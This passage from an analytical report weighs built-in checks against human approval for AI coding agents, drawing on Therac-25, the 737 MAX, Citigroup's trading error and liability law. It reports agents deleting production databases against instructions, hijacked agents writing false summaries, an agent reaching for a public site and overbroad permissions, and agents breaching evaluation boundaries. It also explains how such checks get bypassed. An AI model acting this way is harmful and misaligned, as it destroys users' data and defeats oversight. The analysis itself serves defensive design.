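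The long tasks were harder to protect because the attackers' goals required the same tools as the user's task. In one case, the user wants a summary of interview feedback, and the attacker wants the summary to present a rejected candidate as a strong hire. A policy can specify which file the agent writes, but code can't check whether the summary is true. Attacks that depended on the meaning of the content made up 84 per cent of those that succeeded on the long tasks. The researchers assumed that the attacker could fool every model that judged such questions, so the policies might do better in practice.

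The test covers hijacked agents but not honest ones that go too far. Sapien takes the user's request as given, and Tiffany and colleagues acknowledge that a vague request produces a loose policy. A request like "handle my inbox" would allow many actions. If the user writes "reply to Bob" and has emails from two Bobs, the policy lets the agent answer either.

### Why consent is hard to encode

Anthropic's classifier has the same difficulty with vague requests. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly treated a request such as "Clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push.

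"No force-push without the user's consent" has the form of a safety property, because any violation happens at a definite moment and the software can stop it. But Schneider's monitor must be able to compute the condition at every step. Software can look up whether an agent has opened a file. To decide whether the user has consented, it must infer from a few words which actions she meant, on which targets, and for how long. Anthropic describes misses in which the classifier treated the user's earlier approval of a similar action as permission for the new one.

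A strict rule could limit consent to the actions the user names. Under that rule, "clean up the PR" would not permit a force-push, but "publish the new version" would not permit the agent to change the version number or build the package either. The user would have to list every step, which is the work she wanted the agent to do. A loose rule could extend consent to anything that serves her goal, which would permit the force-push.

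No single division between human approval and built-in checks suits everybody. Two engineers may both tell an agent to "clean up" a branch. One works alone, force-pushes every day, and wants the agent to do the same. The other shares the branch with three colleagues, who would lose their work if the agent force-pushed.

Anthropic chose a fairly strict reading. It instructs the classifier to treat "can we fix this?" as a question and not as an order.

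People still need to write instructions in advance when a model judges the actions. Anthropic's classifier comes with more than twenty rules about what to block, and users can add a description of the websites, storage and code projects they trust. Ravindran and Deochake tested a language model on their 20 scenarios, giving it the facts both with and without explicit rules. It judged all 20 correctly with the rules but only 15 without them, blocking four harmless requests and allowing a dangerous one.

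A company could instead define consent as a recorded event. One of Kaptein and colleagues' policies blocks certain agents from acting outside the company unless a human approval appears earlier in the path. Software can apply this rule without interpreting anybody's words. But as written, a single approval would cover every later outside action in the same task, which is much the same mistake as the classifier's. Tying each approval to one exact action would fix this, but a person would have to answer a prompt each time. People who write their own rules seem to choose such prompts too, since most of the rules in Yan's experiment were "ask".

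### Hard limits on a few irreversible actions

Defenders of built-in checks can reply that a company doesn't need to encode consent for everything. A few actions, such as deleting a production database that has no verified backup, are so damaging and so rarely necessary that software can refuse them whatever the user meant. Software can make this check using facts about the database and its backups, without interpreting the request. Anthropic's "hard denies" follow this approach.

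The cost of a hard limit depends mostly on how often people have a good reason to do what it forbids. Suppose a company needs to delete a production database five times a year, and doing it by hand takes an engineer 15 minutes. At $60 an hour, the limit costs $75 a year, which is tiny compared with the $100,000 loss it avoids. Now suppose the company's agents make 20 legitimate force-pushes a day, each of which would take an engineer two minutes by hand. Over 250 working days, a hard limit on force-pushes would cost $10,000 a year. The company might still pay this to protect branches that many people share, but probably not to protect an engineer's private branch.

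Even a narrow rule can block an action it should permit if it describes that action slightly wrongly. In one short task, a Sapien policy used "London Luxury Hotel" where the database had "London Luxury". After a refusal, agents on the long tasks found an acceptable call within one retry 84 per cent of the time. On the short tasks, the policy often refused the action the user had asked for, leaving the agent no alternative, and 11 of the 20 tasks with a refusal failed.

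Hard limits also need some context, though less than consent does. The software needs labels showing which databases are in production, and a wrong label defeats the rule. It also has to be able to determine what an action will do. Tiffany and colleagues note that a call to a tool for sending money includes the recipient and the amount, so a rule can easily restrict it. A tool that runs any Python program the agent writes is much harder to restrict, because the software would have to analyse the program. This is another reason to enforce the limit at the database server, where the deletion is explicit.

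Many requests are for actions a company can neither forbid outright nor safely allow. Tiffany and colleagues suggest that Sapien could detect a vague request and ask the user to clarify it before writing the policy. That would settle which Bob a user meant, but it would work less well for the engineer who wants old files cleaned up, because she can't say which databases to delete until the agent has found them. The software could instead leave a gap in the policy, as Sapien does for a TODO list, let the agent search, and then ask her to choose from the results. A deterministic rule could then limit the agent to the databases she chose.

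## How built-in checks fail

Once the engineer has chosen which old databases to delete, a deterministic rule can limit her agent to those. Even if the rule is right, the check that applies it can fail. Somebody may have removed the check, or it may work from false information. A user may click past it, or the agent may reach the database by a route the check doesn't cover. A check can also do harm itself, with nobody able to switch it off. The best-documented cases come from medicine, aviation and finance.

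### Safety left to one program or one sensor

The Therac-25 was a radiotherapy machine built by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited. It gave patients massive overdoses in six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*).

The Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, could treat a patient with a weak electron beam or with X-rays, which it made by firing a much stronger beam at a metal target. A turntable moved the right equipment into the beam's path. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, it hit the patient directly. Earlier models had hardware interlocks that kept the beam off when the turntable was in the wrong position for it. According to Computing Cases' *System Safety*, the designers removed many of these interlocks from the Therac-25 and left safety almost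 entirely to its software.

At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, in 1986, an operator entered X-ray treatment by mistake and quickly changed it to electrons. The software could miss a change made in the first eight seconds or so after the original entry, while the machine was setting its magnets. One part of the program set the beam for X-rays, while another positioned the turntable for electrons. The screen showed the correct treatment, but the patient received an overdose. The machine then paused with the message "Malfunction 54", which was no use to the operator. She was used to harmless pauses, so she pressed the key to proceed, and the patient received a second dose.

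The older Therac-20 had a related programming error. According to BTW Media, the error could blow fuses, but separate protective circuits kept the beam off. The comparison suggests that the Therac-25's lack of such circuits mattered more than the quality of its code.

One of the manufacturer's remedies was a circuit that detects an unsafe level of radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse. Leveson and Turner describe it as independent protection against a wide range of hardware failures and software errors. It works even against undiscovered errors because it measures the radiation directly and doesn't rely on data from the program.

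According to *The Therac-25 Incidents*, the Therac-25 manufacturer's first safety analysis left out the software, although nearly all responsibility for safety rested on it. Adding hardware isn't always enough either. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain. A company makes the same mistake if it protects its database with two checks that both run inside the agent's own program.

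A working check can also fail if it receives bad information. MCAS, a function in the Boeing 737 MAX's flight control software, pushed the nose down when the angle between the wing and the oncoming air became too high. MCAS moved the aircraft instead of blocking an action, but like a built-in check, it applied its rule without human approval. The aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one at a time.

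The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2022), which had certified the aircraft, found that a false high reading from one sensor made MCAS lower the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface at the tail. The pilots could counter this with an electric switch, but releasing the switch reset MCAS, and five seconds later it lowered the nose again. Each command moved the stabiliser by a further fixed amount, whatever its position. After several commands, pulling back on the controls was no longer enough to raise the nose.

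This happened more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 before it crashed into the Java Sea in October 2018, and four times in about six minutes on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *Final Committee Report*, which the committee's Democratic staff wrote. Boeing had intended an alert for disagreement between the sensors to be standard, but it worked only on aircraft with an optional display.

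Boeing changed the software so that MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors, acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and always leaves the pilots enough control to recover. The FAA also required that safe flight after a foreseeable failure of the stabiliser system no longer depend on how quickly the crew carried out an emergency procedure.

At the engineer's company, the list of production databases is the equivalent of the single sensor. A second source of information could expose a wrong label on that list. For example, the software could refuse to delete any database that customers had used in the past week, whatever its label.

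An AI reviewer may get false information from an attacker. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs, a testing company, to hide malicious instructions in material that agents would read. Anthropic reports that 19.03 per cent of the attacks succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol without a reviewer, and 5.83 per cent succeeded with Codex's automatic reviewer switched on. None succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 per cent succeeded against those models without a check, so the test provides little evidence of how much protection auto mode's classifier added. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer.

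### Warnings that a trader could dismiss

On 2 May 2022, a Citigroup trader in London meant to sell $58 million of European shares. The trader typed 58 million into the field for the number of share index units instead of the field for their value. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the order came to $444 billion, spread over 349 stocks.

Two British regulators fined the bank, and each published a *Final Notice* (2024) detailing what the bank's checks had done. The regulators were the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which polices market conduct, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), which supervises the soundness of banks.

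The trader checked the size of the order in a single field, which should have shown the number of units multiplied by the index's last price. The data feed for that price was down, so the software used −1 instead. The field showed −58,000,000, the number the trader expected. Other fields on the same screen showed the true total.

At 08:56, a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which 18 were visible without scrolling. Hard blocks had produced 65 of the warnings and soft blocks the rest. The trader could choose "Override soft warnings" or "Cancel all", and overrode the soft warnings without reading the whole list. A final box showed the total value of what remained, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked OK.

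| What happened to the orders | Number of orders | Value (rounded) |
|---|---|---|
| The trader entered them | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks in the order system cancelled them | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system refused them because of missing data or closed markets | 7 | $7bn |
| The trading system suspended them after selling had begun | 242 | $163bn |
| Nothing suspended them before the trader cancelled | 42 | $24.6bn |

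The bank sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times the intended amount, before the trader cancelled the orders at 09:10. It would probably have sold far more if the trader had not chosen a program that spread the sales over the whole day. The bank lost $48 million, and an index of European shares fell just over 4 per cent within five minutes of the first sales.

The hard blocks, which the trader could not override, stopped $248 billion. The soft blocks stopped nothing because the trader dismissed all 646 of their warnings with one click.

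But the hard blocks let through $196 billion of orders because their limits were so high. They cancelled an order for a single stock only if it exceeded $2 billion or 200 million shares. The 291 orders that passed averaged about $670 million each. Citigroup later reduced the dollar limit to $250 million. Under that limit, they could have totalled at most $73 billion.

The London desk also had no hard limit on the value of a whole basket of shares. Citigroup's equivalent desk in New York had had one since 2013, and by 2022 it was $4 billion. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled the entire order. London had a soft limit of $100 million on a basket, but that morning it produced only a warning that the software could not find the total value because market data was missing.

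A hard limit has to be higher than the largest trade the desk might legitimately make, or it will stop real business. A soft limit can be much closer to the size of an ordinary trade, because a trader with a good reason can continue. For orders in a single stock, Citigroup's soft limit was $50 million, a fortieth of its hard limit. The lower limit detects many more errors, but it prevents them only if somebody reads the warning and acts on it.

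A bank can make its soft blocks harder to dismiss by accident. One warning that the basket is worth $444 billion would be clearer than 711 warnings about its parts. The bank could also require a colleague to release any basket above the soft limit, which would turn the warning into a human approval step.

Even a hard block gives no protection once the user switches it off, and people may switch off a very strict one to get their work done. Zhong and colleagues describe a user of the coding tool Cursor who disabled its protection against deletion so that the agent could clear up duplicate files. The agent later deleted 90 per cent of the project. The user would have been safer with a way to permit deletions in one folder for one task. Fixed rules that were too loose or too strict for the task contributed to 130 of Zhong and colleagues' 290 reports.

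### A payout that nobody could stop

Citigroup's trader could cancel the orders, but when the people who ran Compound, a lending service on the Ethereum blockchain, found an error in its payouts in 2021, they could not stop the payouts.

Compound is a program that no single company can change. Holders of its digital token, COMP, vote on each change, and an approved change takes effect only after a fixed delay, so the whole process takes about seven days. At the end of September 2021, an approved update introduced a bug that let some users claim far more COMP than the program owed them. Robert Leshner, Compound's founder, said publicly that nobody had a control to turn off the payouts and that any fix had to go through the same seven-day process.

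About $80 million worth of tokens was exposed at first. A few days later, while the fix was still pending, someone used a function anyone could call to move more tokens into the faulty part of the program, exposing over $60 million more.

The delay gave users time to withdraw before anyone who gained enough votes could rewrite the program and take their deposits. But it also held up a repair for the same length of time.

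One remedy is to let somebody pause the program without letting them change it. If they misuse that power, they cause a delay, whereas someone who could rewrite the rules could take everything. Compound already had a guardian who could pause new loans and some other functions, but not the payouts.

Companies that run agents need a similar stop, and it has to work even when the agent and its checks fail. Summer Yue had to run to her computer because her messages did not stop the agent that was deleting her email. Citigroup's trader needed several attempts to cancel the orders. A company could give its engineers a switch that revokes the agent's credentials at the database server, which would work whatever the agent did next.

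### Routes and permissions that bypass the check

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted the production database of Jason Lemkin, a software investor, even though he had told it not to change anything. Wang and colleagues trace the deletion to a sandbox configuration that gave the agent write access to production systems during development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company was introducing automatic separation between development and production databases. This works even if the agent ignores instructions, because it can't delete a database it can't access.

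In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had been involved in an interruption to an Amazon cloud service in December 2025, after deciding to delete and recreate the environment it was working on. Amazon blamed user error, saying that an engineer's account had broader permissions than expected and that the involvement of an AI tool was a coincidence. It added that the interruption affected a single cost-reporting service in one region and that Kiro requests authorisation by default.

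The two accounts are compatible. The permissions may have been too broad, and the agent may have used them in a way the engineer would not have. Amazon's remedy included requiring peer review before anyone gets access to production systems, which suggests that it considered the permissions easier to fix than the agent's behavior.

Users of Claude Code create similar gaps when they permit every Python program or every command. Nearly half of active command-line users had done so by June 2026, and Anthropic reports that the share was rising by about five percentage points every five weeks. Auto mode suspends these rules but leaves them in the settings, so they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

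A user who permits all Python programs is probably thinking of the harmless script she has just run, and may not realise that she has also permitted Python programs that delete files. A check that blocks only the usual command for deleting a file is too narrow, because an agent can delete the same file in many other ways. Filters that judged a command's text and missed its effect contributed to 52 of Zhong and colleagues' reports. Adding rules doesn't necessarily solve this. VS Code Copilot has 122 default rules for commands, written in about 5,600 lines of code, which is far from the small, fully testable mechanism that Anderson recommended.

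Sandboxes restrict what a command can do, regardless of how it is written, but they have to let the agent reach the files it needs. They contributed to 41 reports, either by blocking legitimate work or by leaving files inside the boundary unprotected. When a command fails inside a sandbox, some tools offer to run it again outside, and repeated offers lead users to turn the sandbox off.

Zhong and colleagues propose attaching the rule to the file itself, so the file system applies it to every program that tries to open the file. They also warn against relying on version control to undo damage, because it covers only selected files and usually keeps the project's history in an ordinary folder that the agent can delete.

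An agent may bypass a check without intending to, by taking a route the check doesn't cover. Anthropic describes an internal case in which an agent failed to upload a report to a company drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. A rule covering only the company drive would have missed that attempt. In another case, an agent that had to set up read-only access to billing records chose a role with full control of the account. A classifier stopped both actions.

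The boundary around a test can also fail. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each disclosed that agents in security evaluations had reached the systems of real organisations. Anthropic described its evaluations as misconfigured. Security evaluations of this kind need a network that blocks connections to everything except the designated test machines, and the agent must not be able to change the network's settings.

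Limits can also become too loose over time. Citigroup's trading system suspended sales of a stock once its price had moved by a set percentage. In March 2020, when the pandemic made markets unusually volatile, staff raised this limit from 5 to 15 per cent. Nobody reviewed it for the next two years, and during the May 2022 error the system suspended only 8 orders under it. The bank restored the 5 per cent limit four days after the error. If staff had given the higher limit an expiry date, somebody would have had to justify keeping it.

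### When the check itself breaks

A check can also crash or lose its data, so its designer has to decide in advance whether actions then go ahead or stop. Reddy and colleagues made their four rules for an airline agent "fail open", meaning that calls go ahead if a rule fails, so that programming errors in the rules would not block harmless calls.

Letting an action through when the rule that checks it crashes is reasonable in a test that measures completed tasks, but risky in a real airline. A rule seems most likely to crash on an unusual booking or a malformed call, and those may be the cases that most need a check. An attacker who learned what made the rule crash could also trigger the crash to get a forbidden cancellation through.

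Failing closed can stop a whole service. On 12 June 2025, a policy record with blank fields crashed a program that checks requests to Google Cloud's services against policies and quotas. Requests could not proceed without the check, so many services around the world were unavailable for hours. In its incident report, Google promised to redesign the program to fail open.

Whether a check should fail open, letting every call through, or fail closed, blocking every call, depends on what each would cost. Suppose a company's classifier is down for an hour, in which 50 agents would normally make 1,000 calls. If one call in 10,000 would cause a loss of $100,000, failing open has an expected cost of $10,000. If failing closed only leaves the agents idle, at $60 each, it costs $3,000 and is the better choice. But if the agents keep an online shop running and an hour's closure would cost $50,000, failing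 open is cheaper.

The company can make different choices for different actions. If nearly all the danger comes from 20 deletions among the 1,000 calls, the software could refuse those and allow the rest. The shop would stay open, and somebody could delete the old files the next day.

Failing closed also requires a safe way to stop. A radiotherapy machine can turn off its beam, and the patient can usually return another day, but an aircraft can't stop in mid-air. When the two sensors on a modified 737 MAX differ by more than 5.5 degrees, the software can't determine which is wrong, so MCAS doesn't activate and the pilots fly without it. In that sense, the new MCAS fails open. This suits MCAS because the aircraft rarely needs it in normal flight, while a false activation can be fatal.

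Two Citigroup systems handled missing data differently on the same morning. The order system could not calculate the basket's value for its soft limit but still let the trader continue. The trading system refused seven orders, partly because it lacked data about them. The FCA concluded that a hard limit on the basket would have prevented the accident, but this depends on the limit either receiving the correct total or refusing a basket without one.

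### What people caused and what they caught

People caused all of these failures in some sense, usually long before the accident. The table compares what they did beforehand with what someone could have done at the time.

| Case | Earlier human decision or mistake | Chance for a person to prevent or limit the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Therac-25, Tyler | Designers removed hardware interlocks | Small before the first dose, because the screen showed the correct treatment |
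| Lion Air 610 | Boeing relied on one sensor, and a repair shop miscalibrated it | The crew could have cut power to the stabiliser's motor |
| Citigroup | Managers left out a limit and set others too high | The trader could have cancelled at either pop-up |
| Compound | Voters approved faulty code | None, because nobody could stop the payouts |
| Replit | The configuration gave the agent access to live data | Lemkin could have refused if the software had asked him |

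Requiring human approval would probably have helped most in the Replit case, since Lemkin had already said he wanted no changes. It would have helped least with the Therac-25, because the screen would have shown the correct treatment when the operator was asked to confirm it. At Citigroup, the trader had two chances to stop the order and approved it both times.

Citigroup also employed people to watch for such errors. The team that normally monitored the desk's trades was on leave, and the team covering for it did not respond to 284 alerts about large orders. It was busy answering clients who asked why the market had fallen. The PRA found that another team's software had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team sent an email about the problem 20 minutes after the trader cancelled the orders.

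The trader finally noticed the error in a separate system that measured the bank's overall position. It should have shown a bet of about $1 billion on a rise in share prices. Instead, it showed a bet of $800 million on a fall, and the figure was growing quickly. This system reported what the bank had actually sold, so it showed the error despite the missing price that had hidden it just over ten minutes earlier.

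The day before the Lion Air aircraft crashed, the same faulty sensor had caused MCAS to lower the nose on another flight. A third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit with no flying duties, recognised the problem and told the crew to switch off the electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta.

In both cases, a person noticed what the machine was doing and had a way to stop it that didn't rely on the faulty part. Two cases aren't enough to show how often people manage this, and accident reports contain little about errors that people caught early. But the two cases do suggest that a company should give the person watching an agent no other task at the time, and a separate view of the agent's effects, such as the number of records left in the database.

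The third pilot's discovery saved only one flight. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log, but not the repeated nose-down movements or the switches that had stopped them. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure concluded that the next day's crew therefore lacked information that could have helped them recognise the problem.

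## Who answers for what an approved or unblocked action does

After the two 737 MAX crashes, Boeing at first blamed the pilots. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) reports that investigators later found the company had misled the Federal Aviation Administration about MCAS, and that the pilots' training materials lacked adequate information about it. An engineer who approves the deletion of a production database could be blamed in a similar way. She approved it, but other people chose the agent, designed the prompt and decided how many requests she had to answer.

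People who want a named approver worry that otherwise everyone will blame the software. Crootof and colleagues describe a fear that people will hand difficult decisions to algorithms to avoid responsibility. Lawmakers therefore sometimes require a human so that somebody is answerable. Philosophers call it a responsibility gap when a machine does harm and nobody controlled it closely enough to deserve the blame. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) presents "meaningful human control", the standard that many states want for weapons, as a way to bridge such gaps.

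Being named may also make a reviewer more careful than the testers in Anthropic's study, who had nothing to lose by approving. But the threat of blame can improve her decision only if she has the time and information to make a better one.

### The moral crumple zone

Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the nearest human operator can absorb blame and so protect the technology's reputation, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed in 2009.

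Ice blocked the sensors that measured the aircraft's airspeed. The autopilot couldn't work without them, so it handed control to the pilots, and the computer no longer prevented a stall. One pilot pulled the nose up and the aircraft stalled. To recover, the pilots had to lower the nose. But once the nose was very high, the computer rejected the sensor reading as invalid and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, the reading became valid again and the warning returned. Neither pilot could feel through the controls what the other was doing. The aircraft hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

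French investigators listed the aircraft's feedback to the crew, the crew's training, and the pilots' responses among the causes. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew about the icing problem and had begun replacing the sensors, though not yet on this aircraft.

Elish thinks the way regulators certify autopilots encourages this. An autopilot counts as working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. If the handover goes badly, the autopilot has not malfunctioned by that standard, so only the pilot is left to blame. Approval prompts could have the same effect. If an agent's software counts as working correctly once it has asked the engineer, any harm she approves is her mistake, even if the prompt showed her only "python3 setup.py".

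Elish writes that the pilots should have had enough knowledge and time to recover, and she doesn't claim they were blameless. Her evidence concerns public blame rather than legal liability, and a few famous accidents can't show how often operators receive too much blame. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, where the press blamed the computer. The operators couldn't have known the machine had malfunctioned, and the accidents became public only after months of inquiry. An engineer who approves a deletion has neither advantage, because the damage is obvious immediately and the approval prompt makes it look as though she could have prevented it.

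Operators can also face prosecution. In 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its software failed to recognise her. The car's original automatic braking, which would probably have stopped it in time, was off while Uber's software was driving. The safety driver was looking down, and police concluded that she had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber, but the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Her neglect doesn't make Uber any less responsible for relying on her attention while a working safety system was switched off.

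### When nobody understands the decision

The operators Elish describes take blame that other people should share. Romanchuk and Bondar argue in *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) that when agents work fast enough, nobody is properly responsible for a decision. They consider companies where agents write code, automated tests check it and a person approves each change.

They define two conditions for responsibility. A person has authority over a decision if the organisation recognises her as the one who makes it. She has capacity if, in the time available, she can work out what the decision does and how it might go wrong, well enough to answer for it. A responsibility vacuum exists for a decision D when

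D occurred, and no one has both authority over D and capacity for D

Romanchuk and Bondar claim that an approver stops verifying requests altogether once they outnumber what she can properly check by some factor that depends on the work. She then approves requests because the tests passed, and her approval becomes a formality. The argument also assumes that every decision needs its own approval, that the organisation values speed over careful checking, and that nobody is responsible for decisions as a batch.

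These premises don't establish that verification stops altogether. Suppose the engineer receives 100 requests an hour and needs two minutes to understand each one, so she can verify 30. If she divides her time equally, each request gets 36 seconds and she may understand none of them. But she could read 30 properly and approve the other 70 unread, and the vacuum would cover only those 70. If she refused them instead, there would be no vacuum, because those actions wouldn't happen. The stronger conclusion follows only if she divides her time equally and approves everything.

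The claim that nobody is responsible also comes partly from the assumptions. Somebody at the company decided to run that many agents with one reviewer. That person had authority over the decision and could have understood it with simple arithmetic. Romanchuk and Bondar exclude such a person by assuming that authority applies only to individual decisions. One remedy they then suggest is to make somebody responsible for a whole batch or system.

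Their definition also includes the moral claim that people can't be responsible for what they don't understand. That is doubtful when they could have found out or refused. A doctor who signs prescriptions without reading them is responsible for the signatures. If her hospital punishes doctors who take time to read them, much of the responsibility moves to the hospital.

Romanchuk and Bondar add that more automated tests make the problem worse, because busy reviewers look at the test results instead of the code. This is plausible when the tests only inform the reviewer, but a built-in check can also settle requests without her. If it settled 70 of the 100, she would have time to read the other 30.

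The paper offers no data and its examples are schematic, but its reasoning supports the narrower conclusion that a company can't treat approvals as evidence that somebody understood the requests if it demands approvals faster than anyone can read. Such a company can slow its agents down, put somebody in charge of the overall results, or accept liability for what the software decides on its own.

### Justifying the system before using it

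Green (2022) argues in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* that the leaders who adopt a system should bear the responsibility. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight and concluded from other research that people mostly can't do what the policies require. He argues that requiring oversight can then do harm, because it reassures the public about a flawed system and gives officials someone to blame.

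In Detroit, police wrongly arrested a Black man after a facial recognition system produced a false match. The police chief blamed sloppy investigative work, and the companies behind the system blamed its operators. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green accepts that the officers could have investigated more thoroughly, but he holds the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to put the system into use.

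Courts can make a similar mistake. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, software that estimates whether a defendant will reoffend, provided they used their own discretion. The court upheld one man's sentence because the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green points out that if the score is not allowed to change any sentence, there is no reason to use it.

He proposes that an agency justify a system in writing before adopting it. The agency would have to show that an algorithm is suitable for the decision, that the algorithm is reliable, and that people can actually oversee it. To show this, developers would run experiments with ordinary people and then with the staff who would use the system. The public or an elected body would review the report and could refuse permission. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar rule, which requires city departments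 to get the council's approval for surveillance technology.

Green goes too far when he suggests that oversight can't make an unacceptable system acceptable. Crootof and colleagues describe software that Michigan used to detect unemployment fraud. An audit found that 93 per cent of its fully automated accusations were wrong, compared with 44 per cent of those a person had reviewed. The two sets of cases may have differed, but the reviewers probably helped. Even so, a system should not be in use if 44 per cent of its reviewed accusations are wrong, and requiring the written justification Green wants might have prevented its use.

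A private company could use much of the procedure, even though it has no voters to consult. Before an agent received access to production systems, a named executive would explain in writing why the agent needs it and report how many of the planted dangerous requests the reviewers caught. Someone outside the team would then decide whether to grant access.

### What the person is there to do

Green judges oversight mainly by whether people correct the algorithm's errors. Crootof and colleagues identify nine reasons for including a person, which gives defenders of oversight a partial reply to Green. They specify what a person needs in order to correct errors, justify decisions or be accountable. The other needs in the table are inferred from each role's purpose.

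| Role | Purpose | What the person needs |
|---|---|---|
| Corrective | Fix errors and bias, and adjust for circumstances | Power to change the result |
| Resilience | Take over or stop the system when it fails | A stop control that still works |
| Justificatory | Give reasons for the decision | Insight into the decision, but not power to change it |
| Dignitary | Show respect for the person affected | A chance to hear that person |
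| Accountability | Answer for the outcome | Power, information, judgement and time |
| Stand-in | Show that something has been done | Only to be present |
| Friction | Slow the system down | A step the software can't skip |
| "Warm body" | Keep a human job | Only to be employed |
| Interface | Help people use the system | Knowledge of the system and its users |

A design that serves one role may fail at another. A button that the engineer must press slows the agent down even if she never reads the request, but it doesn't make her accountable in any fair sense. The stated reason for including a person may also not be the real one. Professionals who want to protect their jobs can argue that they are needed to catch errors. The Social Science Research Council (2026) notes that unions see laws requiring a human in the loop as vital protection against job losses. Protecting jobs is a legitimate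 aim, but it isn't evidence that the person makes the system safer.

Crootof and colleagues want lawmakers to state which role they intend the human to play, or to make companies state it. A company would presumably be reluctant to write that its engineer is there to take the blame. If it wrote instead that she is accountable for deletions, it would be committing itself to giving her the four things in the table: the freedom to refuse without being punished, a view of what the deletion would destroy, enough knowledge to judge it, and two minutes to do so. If she had all four and approved carelessly, it would be fair to blame her, but if she lacked one, whoever withheld it would share the blame.

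This reply has limits because many of the policies Green surveyed promise that people will protect the public from errors. If a reviewer doesn't do that, we can't defend her by saying that she slows the system down.

### When a built-in check lets the deletion through

If a built-in check allows a deletion, there is no approver to blame, so responsibility depends on what went wrong and who could have prevented it.

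| What went wrong | Who could most easily have prevented it |
|---|---|
| The production database was missing from the rule's list | The author of the rule, or the manager who gave nobody the job of updating it |
| The classifier took "clean up old files" as permission to delete the database | The vendor |
| The agent's account had deletion rights it didn't need | The company that deployed the agent |
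| The user had permitted every Python program | The user, and the vendor if it knew that users often do this |

Several of these failures can happen together, and each person involved can blame the others. Financial regulators avoided much of that argument at Knight Capital and Citigroup by fining the firms, which were responsible for having adequate controls no matter who made the mistake.

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive takes a similar approach to compensation. It entered into force on 8 December 2024, and EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853* gives member states until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. According to the European Parliament's summary, it covers products placed on the market or put into service after that date, and software now counts as a product. This includes AI systems and software that runs as an online service, according to Pliauskaite (2024),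 in *EU Product Liability Directive Reform*. The directive treats a company that develops an AI system as the system's manufacturer, as DataGuidance explains.

An injured person has to show that the product was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, given its foreseeable uses. It is unclear how courts will apply this test to a classifier that misses 17 per cent of overreach. A vendor that knows nearly half its users grant very broad permissions would struggle to argue that such use was unforeseeable.

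Suppose an agent deletes the database of a photo storage service. A customer who lost her family pictures could claim against the agent's maker if the agent was defective. The storage company couldn't claim for its own loss, because the directive compensates only natural persons and excludes data used for professional purposes. It would have to rely on its contract with the vendor, and *Humans Outside the Loop* identifies contractual limits on liability as one way AI companies distance themselves from the harm their products cause. The article proposes moving liability from the humans in the loop to those outside it.

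If the storage company's engineer approved the deletion, the agent's maker would still owe the customer full compensation for damage caused by a defect, because the directive doesn't reduce a manufacturer's liability when a third party also contributed. But if a user approves the deletion of her own photos, a court may reduce or refuse her compensation if she was at fault. An approval prompt could therefore shift part of the loss from the vendor to consumers who supervise their own agents.

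### What the logs can prove

The outcome of such cases may depend on records. Law360's *EU Product Liability Directive 2024/2853* (2025) lists duties to disclose evidence among the directive's changes. If a company fails to comply with a court order to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise.

An approval log usually shows who clicked, when, and on which request, but it doesn't show what the reviewer understood. Romanchuk and Bondar point out that an approval looks the same in the records whether the reviewer studied the change or only saw that the tests had passed. Better records would help a little. If an engineer approved a long script after two seconds, she almost certainly didn't read it, but if she took two minutes, she may have read it or may have been doing something else. The log should also keep the exact prompt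 she saw and the number of requests she answered that hour, since both affect whether it is fair to blame her.

The log of a deterministic rule shows which test ran, on what information, and with what result, but not whether the rule was right. If the list labelled the production database as a test copy, the log would still record a correctly executed check. Similarly, passing software tests show that the code builds and passes the existing tests, but not that those tests are adequate or that the change does what anyone intended.

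Investigators can, however, rerun a deterministic rule if the company has kept the rule and the list as they were that day. They can reproduce the decision, then correct the label and see whether the rule would have blocked the deletion. They can't repeat the engineer's decision, because she now knows what happened. The company can rerun a classifier on the same input many times, but may get different answers.

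Both kinds of log tend to record the last step before the harm. They may name the engineer who approved the deletion but not the manager who gave her 100 requests an hour, or record the rule's result but not who edited the list. An investigator who has only those logs will start with the engineer. To make the other decisions as easy to trace, the company should record who set the reviewer's workload, who granted the agent its permissions and who last changed each rule, along with their reasons.
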